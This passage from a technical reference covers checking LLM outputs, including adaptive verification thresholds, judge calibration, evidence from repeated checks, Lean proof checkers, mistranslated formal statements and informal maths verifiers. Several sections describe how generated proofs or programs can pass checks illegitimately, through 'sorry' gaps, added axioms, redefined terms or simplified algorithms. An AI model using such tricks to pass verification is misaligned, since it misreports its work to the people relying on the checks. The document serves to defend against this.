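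The two mistakes are rarely equally bad. For a security patch, a wrong acceptance might be as bad as running 100 strong checks and a wrong rejection only as bad as running 4, which gives thresholds of 0.99 for accepting and 0.25 for rejecting. A wrong rejection is worse when the generator has no attempts left. When each mistake is less bad than running two strong checks, the thresholds cross and the strong check is never worth running.

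### Calibration and sharpness

These thresholds work only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of outputs scored 0.8 are correct. Suppose an overconfident judge gives 0.95 to outputs of which only 80% are correct. The system accepts them at an average loss of 2 per output, while checking every one would have limited the loss to 1 per output.

A calibrated judge can still be useless. If half of all outputs are correct, a judge that gives every output 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish correct outputs from incorrect ones. A useful judge also needs sharpness, meaning its scores are often close to 0 or 1. The table compares four calibrated judges when half of the outputs are correct and either mistake carries a penalty of 10.

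| Scores the judge gives | Outputs sent to the strong verifier | Average cost per output |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | All | 1 |
| 0.2 or 0.8, equally often | All | 1 |
| 0.05 or 0.95, equally often | None | 0.5 |
| 0.01 or 0.99, equally often | None | 0.1 |

The second judge knows much more than the first but saves nothing, because its scores never cross a threshold.

Kiyani and colleagues measured both properties on competition mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini writing the solutions and DeepSeek-Chat scoring them. The average distance of a score from 0.5, which can be at most 0.5, was 0.467 on easy problems (level 2) and 0.358 on the hardest (level 5). They also report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

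On the easy problems, DeepSeek's scores were sharp and usually ranked correct solutions above wrong ones, but as probabilities they were worse than a constant. Their Brier score was 0.089, while giving every solution a score of 0.922, the fraction that were correct, would have achieved 0.072. On the hardest problems, DeepSeek's scores did better than a constant, with a Brier score of 0.203 compared with 0.250.

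### Calibration on a new task

A developer can correct a judge's scores using labelled examples, but the correction may not work on another task. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this with thirteen judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, code and summaries. In the main experiment, the eight small open models used as judges had an average uncorrected Brier score of 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested separately, scored 0.232.

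The researchers compared two standard corrections. Temperature scaling moves all scores towards or away from 0.5 by one fitted factor, and Platt scaling also fits a shift up or down. They fitted each correction either on a different task or on 16 labelled examples from the new task. The table gives the share of cases where the correction made the Brier score worse.

| Correction | Fitted on another task | Fitted on 16 examples from the new task |
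|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab's summary compares the 9% with the 34%, which mixes the effect of the labels with the effect of the method. With temperature scaling in both cases, labels from the new task helped only a little. Each task was also tested on only 24 answers. The safest reading is that a few labels from the new task are worth having, and that Platt scaling transfers poorly.

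Unlabelled examples can't replace labelled ones. Two tasks can have outputs that look the same to the judge even though 25% are correct in one and 75% in the other. The judge must give the same score in both, so its score will differ from the true rate by at least 0.25 in at least one of them. Afrin and Shihab use this argument to prove that no method can guarantee calibration from unlabelled data alone without further assumptions about the new task.

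*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tests how well models' stated confidence matches their accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score, 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst, 0.367. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped, but newer models were not always better calibrated, so their calibration still needs to be measured.

### Thresholds that adjust during use

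SSV doesn't need calibrated scores because it learns its thresholds as it runs. The user sets target rates α for false acceptance and β for false rejection. The algorithm then processes each output as follows.

1. The weak verifier scores the output.
2. If the score is between the two thresholds, the strong verifier decides.
3. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system normally accepts the output, and if it is below the lower threshold, the system normally rejects it. In both cases, however, it sends a small random share of outputs to the strong verifier and follows that verdict instead.
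4. After each strong verdict, the algorithm adjusts a threshold. Wrong outputs move the upper threshold and correct outputs move the lower one.

Suppose the false-acceptance target is 10% and the basic step is 0.01. A wrong output that scores above the upper threshold raises the threshold by 0.009, and any other wrong output lowers it by 0.001. These changes cancel out when 10% of wrong outputs score above the threshold, which is the target.

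The random audits in step 3 are essential. Suppose the upper threshold is 0.8 and the tasks change, so that the judge now gives 0.95 to almost every output, including many that are wrong. Without audits, the system would accept almost all of them, rarely call the strong verifier, and would not detect the errors. If it audits 5% of confident cases, 1,000 high-scoring outputs produce about 50 strong verdicts. If a fifth of the outputs are wrong, about ten of those verdicts will reveal an error.

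Each error found this way stands for about 20 that could have occurred, so the algorithm multiplies its step by 20. In the example, one audited error raises the threshold by 0.18 instead of 0.009. Fewer audits therefore save money but make the thresholds less stable.

### What the guarantee covers

Kiyani and colleagues prove that SSV keeps both error rates close to their targets for any sequence of tasks, any generator and any weak verifier, however badly calibrated. The proof treats the strong verifier's verdict as the truth. With probability at least 1 − δ, the false-acceptance rate is at most α plus a margin of

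(1 + 2η/*q*)/(η*N*) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(*Nq*)) + ln(4/δ)/(3*Nq*),

where *N* is the number of wrong outputs so far, *q* is the lowest audit rate and η is the basic step. The false-rejection rate has the same margin, with *N* as the number of correct outputs.

With audits of 10% of confident cases, a step of 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the margin shrinks from about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs to 3 points after 100,000. With a target of 10%, the rate is therefore guaranteed only to be below about 45% after the first 1,000. The measured rates were much closer to their targets, finishing between 4.3% and 5.4% in mathematics and Sudoku with targets of 5%, although the step sizes and starting thresholds varied between tasks.

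The guarantee covers only average rates, so it doesn't apply to any single output or particular kind of task. If 900 wrong outputs come from easy tasks and 100 from hard ones, the system could accept all 100 from the hard tasks and still meet a 10% target by rejecting the other 900. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that their method controls errors only on average, because it uses the score but not the content of the task.

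Nor does a low false-acceptance rate ensure high precision when most outputs are wrong.

### Sudoku and mathematics

In the Sudoku experiment, GPT-4o-mini filled in 4×4 grids one digit at a time. DeepSeek-Chat estimated the probability that each digit was correct, and the strong verifier was a program that compared the digit with the puzzle's only solution.

| Target for both error rates | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
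|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| 30% | 34.5% | 0.68 |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

With a target of 1%, SSV used 46% fewer strong checks than a system that checked every move with the strong verifier, and it solved almost as many puzzles. Most puzzles remained unsolved even when the strong verifier checked every move, because it could reject a wrong digit but not supply the right one.

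SSV saved less on the hardest mathematics problems. It solved 60% of them with 2 strong checks per problem. Using the strong verifier on every answer solved 63.5% with 2.8 checks per problem. The judge's scores for correct and wrong solutions overlapped more on these problems, so fewer cases were clear. The strong verifier here was GPT-4o, which compared each final answer with the answer key.

Both experiments measure how many strong checks SSV saves when the strong verifier already has the answer. In practice, the strong verifier would more likely be a person, who costs more and sometimes makes mistakes.

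### Choosing between cheap judges

SSV relies on a single weak verifier, which may suit some tasks better than others. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends it to several weak verifiers, or judges. The algorithm picks one judge at random for each answer, gradually favouring cheap judges whose scores have been close to the strong verifier's verdicts. Each judge has its own thresholds. The algorithm also combines the judge's score with the share of the generator's other answers that agree with the one being judged.

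They tested the new algorithm with two small models as judges, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, which cost a tenth and a fifth as much as a strong check. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each problem, and blocks of easy and hard problems alternated. The target for both error rates was 20%. The table gives false-acceptance rates for SSV with each judge alone and for the new algorithm, then the average cost per answer in the same order.

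| Problems | 1.5B alone | 3B alone | Both judges | Cost, in strong checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77% | 58% | 16% | 0.37, 0.34, 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles | 56% | 84% | 18% | 0.37, 0.40, 0.37 |
| General knowledge | 40% | 33% | 20% | 0.29, 0.34, 0.28 |
| Linear equations | 48% | 26% | 14% | 0.27, 0.37, 0.26 |

The new algorithm also solved more problems on every set. In competition mathematics, for example, it solved 73.3%, compared with 69.8% for the better single judge. It met both error targets throughout, while SSV with a single judge missed the false-acceptance target every time. These misses don't necessarily contradict the theorem, because its margin is wide for short runs, but they show how weak its guarantee is over a few hundred problems.

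The comparison doesn't show that choosing between judges caused the improvement, because the new algorithm also used the agreement between answers and corrected each judge's scores with the strong verdicts it had collected. On competition mathematics, the judges' raw scores averaged about 0.83 even for wrong answers, so the extra information may have mattered more than the choice of judge. A single judge with the same additions would have been a fairer baseline.

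The reported figures are also inconsistent. The costs imply that the cheaper judge handled about 87% of the competition mathematics answers, but the reported chance of choosing it was only 55% on easy problems and 19% on hard ones.

The algorithm uses random audits only to learn, so an accepted answer stays accepted even if an audit finds that it is wrong. This would be odd in a real system. SSV follows the audit's verdict, which adds no work once the check has run.

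### How passed checks add up

When nobody can run a strong check on the whole output, a reviewer may still be able to run several partial checks. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a rule for how many passes are enough. The rule comes from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a verifier with limited resources questions a powerful but untrusted prover.

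A reviewer checks one fixed claim, for example that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The evidence score starts at 1. If a false claim passes a check with probability at most *q*, each pass multiplies the score by 1/*q*. The reviewer rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim.

With *q* = 0.2, each pass multiplies the evidence by 5, so three passes give 125, which exceeds the 100 required for δ = 0.01. A false claim passes all three checks with probability at most 0.2³, or 0.8%.

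The reviewer can stop at any point without weakening this guarantee. For a false claim, the next check multiplies the evidence by 5 with probability at most 0.2 and otherwise reduces it to 0, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. The evidence therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, by a theorem called Ville's inequality.

How likely a claim is to be true after passing its checks depends partly on how likely it was beforehand, so a likelihood ratio of 125 does not mean that the claim is 125 times more likely to be true than false. Suppose true claims always pass, and false claims pass all three checks 1 time in 125. A claim that passes all three is then true 98% of the time if 30% of all claims are true, but only 56% of the time if 1% are.

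More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If a true claim passes each check 95% of the time, it passes three in a row about 86% of the time.

### Where the value of *q* comes from

The bound *q* must hold for every false claim, regardless of what happened earlier in the review or how the LLM answers, so an average measured on past outputs is not enough. In the schedule example, the reviewer lists every requirement, such as that a speaker's two sessions don't overlap, and checks one at random against the original records. If at least one of the *J* requirements is violated, the check finds a violation with probability at least 1/*J*, so a false claim passes with probability at most *q* = 1 − 1/*J*.

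When the list of requirements is long, each passed check is only weak evidence that the output meets them all. With 100 requirements, a 5% limit on false acceptance and a reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule must require more than 300 passed checks, which is more work than checking every requirement once.

Some checks test a whole output at once. To check whether matrix *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, a reviewer can choose a random vector *r* of zeros and ones and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing five independent checks is at most about 3%.

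The reviewer's mistakes weaken the evidence. If the reviewer carries out a check correctly with probability at least *c*, a false claim can pass with probability up to 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). With *q* = 0.2 and *c* = 0.9, this is 0.28. Three passes then give evidence of only 46, and it takes a fourth to exceed 100.

Several easy checks can be safer than one complete but difficult check. In a numerical example by Zhang and colleagues, a person who checks a matrix product by multiplying the matrices directly makes a mistake up to 6.2% of the time, which exceeds a 5% limit on false acceptance. Five random checks with the same total effort keep the risk below 3.3%. The researchers assumed these human error rates and did not test people.

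### Repeating the same judge

Repeated passes multiply the evidence only if each new check could still catch a false claim that passed the earlier ones. Suppose an LLM judge passes every true claim and 20% of false ones, and always gives the same verdict on the same claim. A false claim that passes once will pass every time, so the second and third passes add no evidence, and the likelihood ratio stays at 5 instead of rising to 125.

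If a false claim that has passed once passes each further check with probability 0.7, three passes give evidence of about 10.

An LLM judge's average false-acceptance rate is also a poor substitute for *q* because the rate varies by task. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted 67% of the correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones without the answer changing. Its acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 4.5.

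On multiple-choice questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam, the verifier accepted 25% of the correct first answers and 32% of the wrong ones. An accepted answer was therefore slightly less likely to be correct than an unchecked one, although the difference may be due to chance. Repeating such a check would not make the answer more trustworthy.

### Trying many candidates

The rule also fails when the claim changes between checks. If each wrong candidate passes a check with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one of ten passes is

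1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

If a check catches 80% of errors, a loop that tries up to ten wrong candidates and returns the first to pass will usually return one of them. A report that the output "passed a check that catches 80% of errors" would be true but misleading.

Requiring three independent passes from each candidate reduces the chance to about 8%, still far above 1%. To keep the total risk below 1% for ten candidates, each candidate needs evidence of 1,000, which takes five passes. Zhang and colleagues state that a revised answer starts a new review and that their theorems don't control the total error over repeated revisions.

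Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, propose a method for the whole loop that limits the chance of returning anything on a task the system can't reliably solve. They compare the problem to p-hacking, in which a researcher keeps testing data until some result looks significant. The stopping rule for repair instead compares the chance of fixing an output with the chance of breaking it.

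1. Before use, the developer collects wrong outputs that received high scores from the verifier.
2. During use, the system compares each new score with this collection. If 4 of 99 stored failures scored at least as high, the result is *p* = (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.05.
3. A fixed formula turns *p* into a factor that multiplies the evidence. One valid formula is 0.5/√*p*, which gives about 2.2 for *p* = 0.05. An unimpressive score with *p* = 1 halves the evidence.
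4. The system returns the current output once the evidence reaches 1/α, and abstains if it runs out of attempts.

With α = 0.05, the evidence must reach 20, which takes four attempts in a row with *p* = 0.05. Cho and Sun tested the method on short Python exercises. They scored each program by the share of visible tests it passed and used hidden tests to determine whether it was correct. The method stopped too early on a wrong program less often than simpler stopping rules did, and still returned programs for many of the tasks that the generator eventually solved.

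The guarantee assumes that on an unsolvable task, each new score is no more likely to be high than a score from the stored failures, even given everything that happened before. A repair loop can easily violate this assumption. If the generator keeps submitting nearly the same wrong program, as small models often did in Verma's experiments, one misleading score repeats and the system counts it as new evidence each time.

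Even when the assumption holds, the evidence is more about whether the system can solve the task than whether its final program is correct. Most of that evidence may have come from earlier candidates, and the final program can still be wrong even if the system is able to solve the task.

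## Proof checkers and informal judges in mathematics and verified software

Passing weak checks builds strong evidence only slowly. But in mathematics, if a theorem and its proof are written in a formal language, a program can check every step, and a single successful run shows that the proof is valid. The theorem as written may still differ from what its author meant.

### What a proof checker settles

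A file for the proof checker Lean contains definitions, a statement and a proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small core program called the kernel checks each one. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that writing such proofs suits LLMs well, because the checker will reject any invalid proof they produce. A planning loop gets its soundness from its hard critics in the same way.

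But a Lean file can compile without proving the intended theorem. Lean lets an author mark a gap with "sorry" and fill it in later, or declare a new axiom. A generator could also redefine a term so that the theorem becomes trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore uses a stricter program called Comparator, which requires the statement and every definition it depends on to be identical to those in a trusted copy. The proof may use only Lean's three standard axioms, and the kernel must check it again from scratch. The user then has to trust only the kernel, Comparator, the sandbox they run in, and the copy of the statement.

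LLMs have become very good at writing proofs that pass a proof checker. SiliconANGLE reports that an internal Anthropic model wrote a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, which mathematicians had expected to take several years. Several dozen agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk is that a formal statement doesn't express the intended claim.

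### Three repairs and three possible answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLogic*, built a repair loop around Lean for logic puzzles in ordinary language. Each puzzle gives some premises and a claim, and the answer is "true", "false" or "unknown". In one puzzle, the claim is that a man called Elian has bad taste. The premises include the following:

- Elian appreciates culture. Anyone who does so travels extensively, and anyone who travels extensively becomes experienced.
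- If Elian is experienced, he can't both lack refinement and be sophisticated.
- Elian is sophisticated.
- He either lacks refinement or has good taste.
- He can't have both good taste and bad taste.

An LLM translates the premises and the claim into Lean. It then generates an argument for each of the three answers and writes a proof for "true" or "false" if it predicts that one exists. Here it can prove the opposite of the claim. Elian is experienced and sophisticated, so he doesn't lack refinement. This means he has good taste and therefore doesn't have bad taste.

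Lean returns one of three results for each proof: "success" if it accepts the proof, "progress" if the proof is valid so far but incomplete, and "error" if something is wrong. After "progress" or "error", the model receives its previous proof, the error messages and whatever remains to be proved, and tries again, up to three times. If none of these repairs succeeds, the model chooses an answer from its own reasoning.

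A failed search for a proof doesn't show that the claim is false, or even that the answer is "unknown", because the model may have missed a proof. If the puzzle left out the premise that Elian is sophisticated, "unknown" would be correct, but four failed attempts to prove the claim and four to disprove it would be only weak evidence of that. A strong check would need two imagined situations that both fit the premises, one in which Elian has bad taste and one in which he doesn't. VeriLogic has no such check, so every "unknown" is tentative.

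Over the repair rounds, the share of proofs that Lean accepted rose from 42.3% to 76.4%. Some of this increase may come just from having extra attempts, since Li and Li found that fresh attempts at Lean proofs did at least as well as repairs. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the complete system answered 96.5% of 1,700 puzzles correctly. This is higher than the share of accepted proofs partly because "unknown" never has a proof. The model can also choose the right answer after its proofs have failed, so a reader who sees only the answer can't tell whether Lean or the model decided it.

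The 96.5% is probably also higher than it would be on new puzzles, because Chen and colleagues kept only puzzles that already had a translation Lean could read and, if the answer was "true" or "false", an accepted proof of that answer.

The share of translations that Lean accepted rose even more during repair, from 58.0% to 99.6%. Lean accepts a translation if its declarations and types fit together. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't show whether the premises match the puzzle. A repair may even edit the target statement, and Lean can't detect whether the edit changes its meaning.

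### Proving the wrong statement

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, catch some of these mistranslations without a judge. If a problem has only one answer, a faithful statement of it can't be provable with two different answers. They replace the answer in the formal statement with a blank, try several values and flag the statement if Lean accepts proofs for two of them.

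For example, one problem asks how many children share 12 sweets if each gets 4. The Lean translation left out the 4 and required only that the answer divide 12. Lean accepted a proof that the answer is 3 and another that it is 6, because both proofs are valid for the mistranslated statement.

Many flagged statements contain a contradiction, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. One problem defines a function *f* on the positive integers by an equation that must hold for every *n*. Setting *n* = 1 gives *f*(1) = 1, and setting *n* = 2 then gives *f*(2) = −1. The translation declared the values of *f* to be natural numbers, which can't be negative, so no such function exists. Lean accepted proofs both that *f*(2023) is 0 and that it is 1.

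Lin and colleagues tested statements written by three open translation models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used their own small provers to try to prove each statement, with the correct answer and seven wrong ones to choose from. The last column below gives the number of flagged statements divided by the number with at least one accepted proof.

| Source of the problems | Some answer proved | Two answers proved (flagged) | Flagged, as a share of those proved |
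|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.8% | 4.7% | 9% |
| AMC 2023 | 38.4% | 4.7% | 12% |
| AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 11.7% | 49% |
| AIME 2025 | 20.3% | 12.2% | 60% |
| AIME 2026 | 14.3% | 5.2% | 36% |

AMC and AIME are American mathematics competitions, and AIME is the harder of the two. In 2025, more than half of the AIME statements that the provers proved were demonstrably wrong. One reason is that hard problems are harder to translate. Another is probably that a small prover can rarely prove a faithful version of a hard problem, while a version with a contradiction may take only a few lines to prove. Mistranslations are therefore overrepresented among the proved statements, so it makes sense to reread the statement when a hard theorem has an unexpectedly easy proof.

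These rates are not typical of every system, partly because training had rewarded the provers for proving two answers at once, which made them unusually good at finding faulty statements. With a much stronger translator, GPT-5.6 Sol, the method flagged 11 of 626 problems. When the provers stopped at the first accepted proof, 0.7–1.2% of the answers they proved from GPT-5.6 Sol's statements differed from the answer key.

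Proving two answers shows that a statement is unfaithful, but a statement that passes the test may still be wrong. Its only provable answer may be the answer to a different problem, or the prover may have failed to find a second provable answer.

### Two judges and a leading question

For everything this test misses, an LLM judge or a person usually checks the meaning by comparing the statement with the original problem. Lin and colleagues gave 225 flagged statements to two LLM judges, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, which saw the problem and the Lean statement but not the proved answers.

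| | GPT-6 Astra: faithful | GPT-6 Astra: unfaithful | GPT-6 Astra: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash: faithful** | 17 | 20 | 0 |
| **Gemini 3.7 Flash: unfaithful** | 0 | 187 | 1 |

If all 225 statements were unfaithful, Gemini wrongly accepted 16% of them and GPT-6 Astra 8%. Gemini accepted all 17 of the statements that GPT-6 Astra got wrong, whereas independent errors would have led both to accept only about 3. Adding Gemini as a second judge would therefore not have caught any more errors. The audit can't show how often the judges reject faithful statements, because it contained only suspect ones.

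For each of the 17, the researchers then told both judges that the problem has a unique answer but that Lean had accepted two, and asked why they considered the statement faithful. Both judges reversed all 17 verdicts.

Lin and colleagues present this as support for their method, but the question was leading. It contained a good argument against the verdict and made clear that the verdict was unwelcome. A judge might reverse its verdict because it understood the argument or simply because it gives way when challenged. Sending the same message about statements known to be faithful would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the audit had no such control. The two accepted proofs are better evidence. So is the researchers' own reading of some cases the models had judged faithful, which identified a specific mistranslation in each.

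In a working loop, the judge's first verdict is the one that matters, because users don't normally have a second proved answer to challenge it with and wouldn't need the judge if they did.

### Verified programs that aren't the right program

The formal statement in a proof about a program can also fail to capture what its author meant. The statement is a specification of what the program's results must satisfy, and the checker confirms that the code meets it. For the sorting function at the start of this reference, a specification that required only an ordered output would accept a function that always returns an empty list.

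In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had experts write specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in the verified programming languages Dafny, Verus and Lean. For some of the hardest tasks, they also proved in Lean that no clause of the specification contradicts itself and that dropping any clause would let unintended programs through. These precautions seem worthwhile, since the paper cites a report of errors in 10% of the specifications in an earlier benchmark that used tests to validate them.

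Even a careful specification often defines only the result, not the method. Bubble sort and merge sort both return a sorted list, but merge sort is much faster on long lists. If the task requires merge sort, a verified bubble sort is the wrong program. Zhao and colleagues therefore added an LLM judge after the formal check to decide whether each verified program uses the requested algorithm. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks.

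| Model | Language | Verified, of 77 | Also approved by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Dafny | 43 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Verus | 20 | 19 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Lean | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Dafny | 38 | 33 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Verus | 11 | 9 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Lean | 18 | 9 |

The judge rejected 30 of the 137 verified programs, including half of GPT-5.3 Codex's in Lean. Zhao and colleagues found two reasons. Some programs passed the checker by assuming something contradictory or leaving a gap in the proof. Others used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. For example, a data structure for tracking connected groups lacked the shortcut that makes it fast.

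A program like Comparator can reliably find the gaps and false assumptions, so an LLM is a poor choice for that task. An LLM judge is more useful for catching the simplified algorithms. A formal specification could in principle rule them out by limiting the number of steps, but this makes both the specification and the proof harder to write. If the judge checks the algorithm instead, the results of an approved program are formally verified, but the judgment that its method is acceptable remains tentative.

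The languages also differ in how reliable their checks are. Dafny relies on an automatic solver for most of the proof, and researchers have found serious bugs in this large program, while Lean checks proofs with a small kernel. Dafny's automation is probably also why Gemini 3 Flash verified six times as many programs in Dafny as in Lean.

### Properties that need little translation

The risk of mistranslation is much smaller when the property is simple and the same for every program. One such property is that a program eventually stops. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use an LLM to find proofs of this for loops in C programs. Here is the core of one of their examples:

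```
while (x > 0) {
    x = x - y;
    y = y + 1;
}
```

If *y* starts at −5, *x* grows at first. But *y* rises by 1 on each pass, so it eventually becomes positive, and from then on *x* falls until the loop ends. To prove that the loop ends, the LLM has to find a ranking function, a quantity that falls with every pass and can't fall forever. Here, a pair of numbers works. The first is 1 − *y* while *y* is zero or negative, and 0 afterwards. The second is *x*, which has to fall only after the first has reached 0.

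The LLM writes the ranking function into marked gaps in the program, along with assertions that the function's value decreases as required. Ordinary code then checks that no required assertion is missing and that the LLM hasn't changed the original program, since otherwise it could prove that an easier program stops. If these checks pass, a verification tool tests whether the assertions always hold. If any check fails, the system sends the resulting message back to the LLM, and if the budget runs out, it returns "Unknown".

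The system proved that 333 of 358 programs stop. The other 25 also stop, but the system failed to prove it, so a loop that treated "Unknown" as "runs forever" would have been wrong about all 25. The proofs also assume that no number grows too large for the computer to store, which a separate check has to establish.

A proof of such a simple property also covers less than the word "verified" may suggest. Suppose a proof shows that programs built from a software library can't crash with a memory error, as long as they run one task at a time and their inputs stay below a set size. It wouldn't show that the library computes the right results, or that it is safe when several tasks run at once. The size limit would matter because some bugs, like the one in TimSort, appear only on large inputs. Within those limits, the proof would cover every possible input.

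### 700 Erdős problems without formal proofs

Most mathematics is still written in ordinary language, which a kernel cannot check. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested the limits of an informal verifier. They ran Aletheia, an agent based on Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open on a public website. Aletheia includes a verifier that checks proofs in ordinary language, and the verifier's results determined which answers people would read.

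According to *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems*, the agent proposed 212 solutions, and mathematicians could mark 200 of them as correct or incorrect. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. But 50 of those 63 solved an often trivial reading of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended. The researchers classed the remaining 13 problems as addressed.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 200 graded |
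|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Solutions that passed the informal verifier | 212 | – |
| Solutions that experts could grade | 200 | 100% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

The verifier accepted 200 proofs. Its precision was 31.5% counting all 63 valid proofs, and 6.5% counting only the 13 that also answered the intended problem. A formal check in Lean that rejected all 137 flawed proofs and passed all 63 valid ones would have raised the second figure only to 21% (13 of 63). Misread problems are common among the apparent successes because, as with the AIME statements, a misreading can make a hard problem easy.

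The screen was still useful because it cut the solutions to read from 700 to 212, few enough for experts to check. But the experts still read about 15 solutions for each problem addressed. Because they concentrated on the 212, the campaign's results can't show how many good arguments the verifier rejected.

*Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* counts four of the 13 solutions as novel, and most of the other problems turned out to have earlier solutions in the literature. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) explains that "open" on the website roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. Dividing 13 by 700 therefore doesn't give the rate at which the agent proves open problems.

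A formal proof doesn't establish that a result is new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes several Erdős problems that GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026, with the proofs formalised in Lean. One of them, number 397, had already appeared in a 2012 test for selecting China's Mathematical Olympiad team. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, treat the validity of a proof, the faithfulness of its statement and the novelty of the result as questions that each need separate evidence.

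Adamczewski and Bloom describe a campaign that did use formal proofs. An agent attempted 353 Lean statements of Erdős problems and their variants, and resolved nine. The nine came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. In one of the others, the answer depended on what Erdős meant by "density". The agent disproved the statement under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. All the proofs were valid, so experts only had to settle what the proofs meant, whereas in the informal campaign 137 flawed arguments also had to be found and discarded.

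### Certified answers without a kernel

In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) try to make informal checking more reliable by having an LLM rewrite a solution as a series of states, each a list of what is known so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate LLM judges check each change, and another checks that the starting state matches the problem. This is meant to expose hidden assumptions. If a proof divides by *n* without establishing that *n* isn't zero, that condition has to appear as a change with no justification.

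If a judge objects, another LLM decides whether the objection is pedantic. If the objection is real, the system attempts a limited number of repairs. It then either certifies the answer or declines to give one.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level problems, mostly in mathematics. It certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. Of the certified mathematics answers, 68 of 73 (93.2%) matched. Both rates are far above the 31.5% in the Erdős screen, but the generator had a much easier task here. It answered 155 of the 185 problems (83.8%) correctly before any checking.

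Theoria certified 97 of the problems the generator solved and 8 of the 30 it got wrong, giving a false-acceptance rate of about 27% and a false-rejection rate of 37%. If only 5% of the answers had been correct, a verifier with these error rates would have had a precision of about 11%. Most of the gap between Theoria and the Erdős screen could come from problem difficulty.

Theoria was also no more precise than a single judge with a simple instruction.

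| Method | Answers certified | Correct | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 185 | 155 | 83.8% |
| Theoria | 105 | 96 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus, 105 most confident scores | 105 | 97 | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5, 105 most confident scores | 105 | 98 | 93.3% |
| Claude Opus, told to abstain if unsure | 148 | 134 | 90.5% |
| Theoria and both scoring judges agree | 67 | 65 | 97.0% |

When allowed to abstain, Claude Opus approved 38 more correct answers than Theoria at nearly the same precision. Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge this, but argue that Theoria is useful because it makes different mistakes from the other judges and leaves a record that people can inspect. The last row supports the claim about different mistakes, although the higher precision comes with far fewer certified answers.

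The stronger evidence for the format comes from an experiment with 95 proofs that each contained one planted error. The same model caught 90 errors when it checked step by step and 79 when it judged the whole proof at once. Most of the difference came from the 32 hidden assumptions, of which step-by-step checking caught 29 and whole-proof judging caught 20. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems. Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted this pattern, because a wrong number is as easy to see in ordinary prose as in a list of changes. However, planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and the format didn't improve precision on the 185 problems.

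The Theoria paper also reports that all 105 certified answers were right under "favorable" grading, which accepts a defensible disagreement with the answer key. That figure is too generous, because when four LLM judges later reviewed the nine disputed answers, they agreed with Theoria on two and with the key on one, and reached no consistent verdict on the other six.

Like Lean, Theoria can't detect every misreading of the problem. If the starting state has "at least" where the problem has "at most" and the judge misses the error, the answer can be wrong even if every later step is sound.

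### Two problems withdrawn because of their checkers

The solution to some open problems is an object that a program can test, so these problems need neither a formal proof nor an informal judge. Such an object, for example a graph or polynomial with certain properties, can be very hard to find but easy to check. Epoch AI based its benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems on this idea, with a program written to check solutions to each problem.

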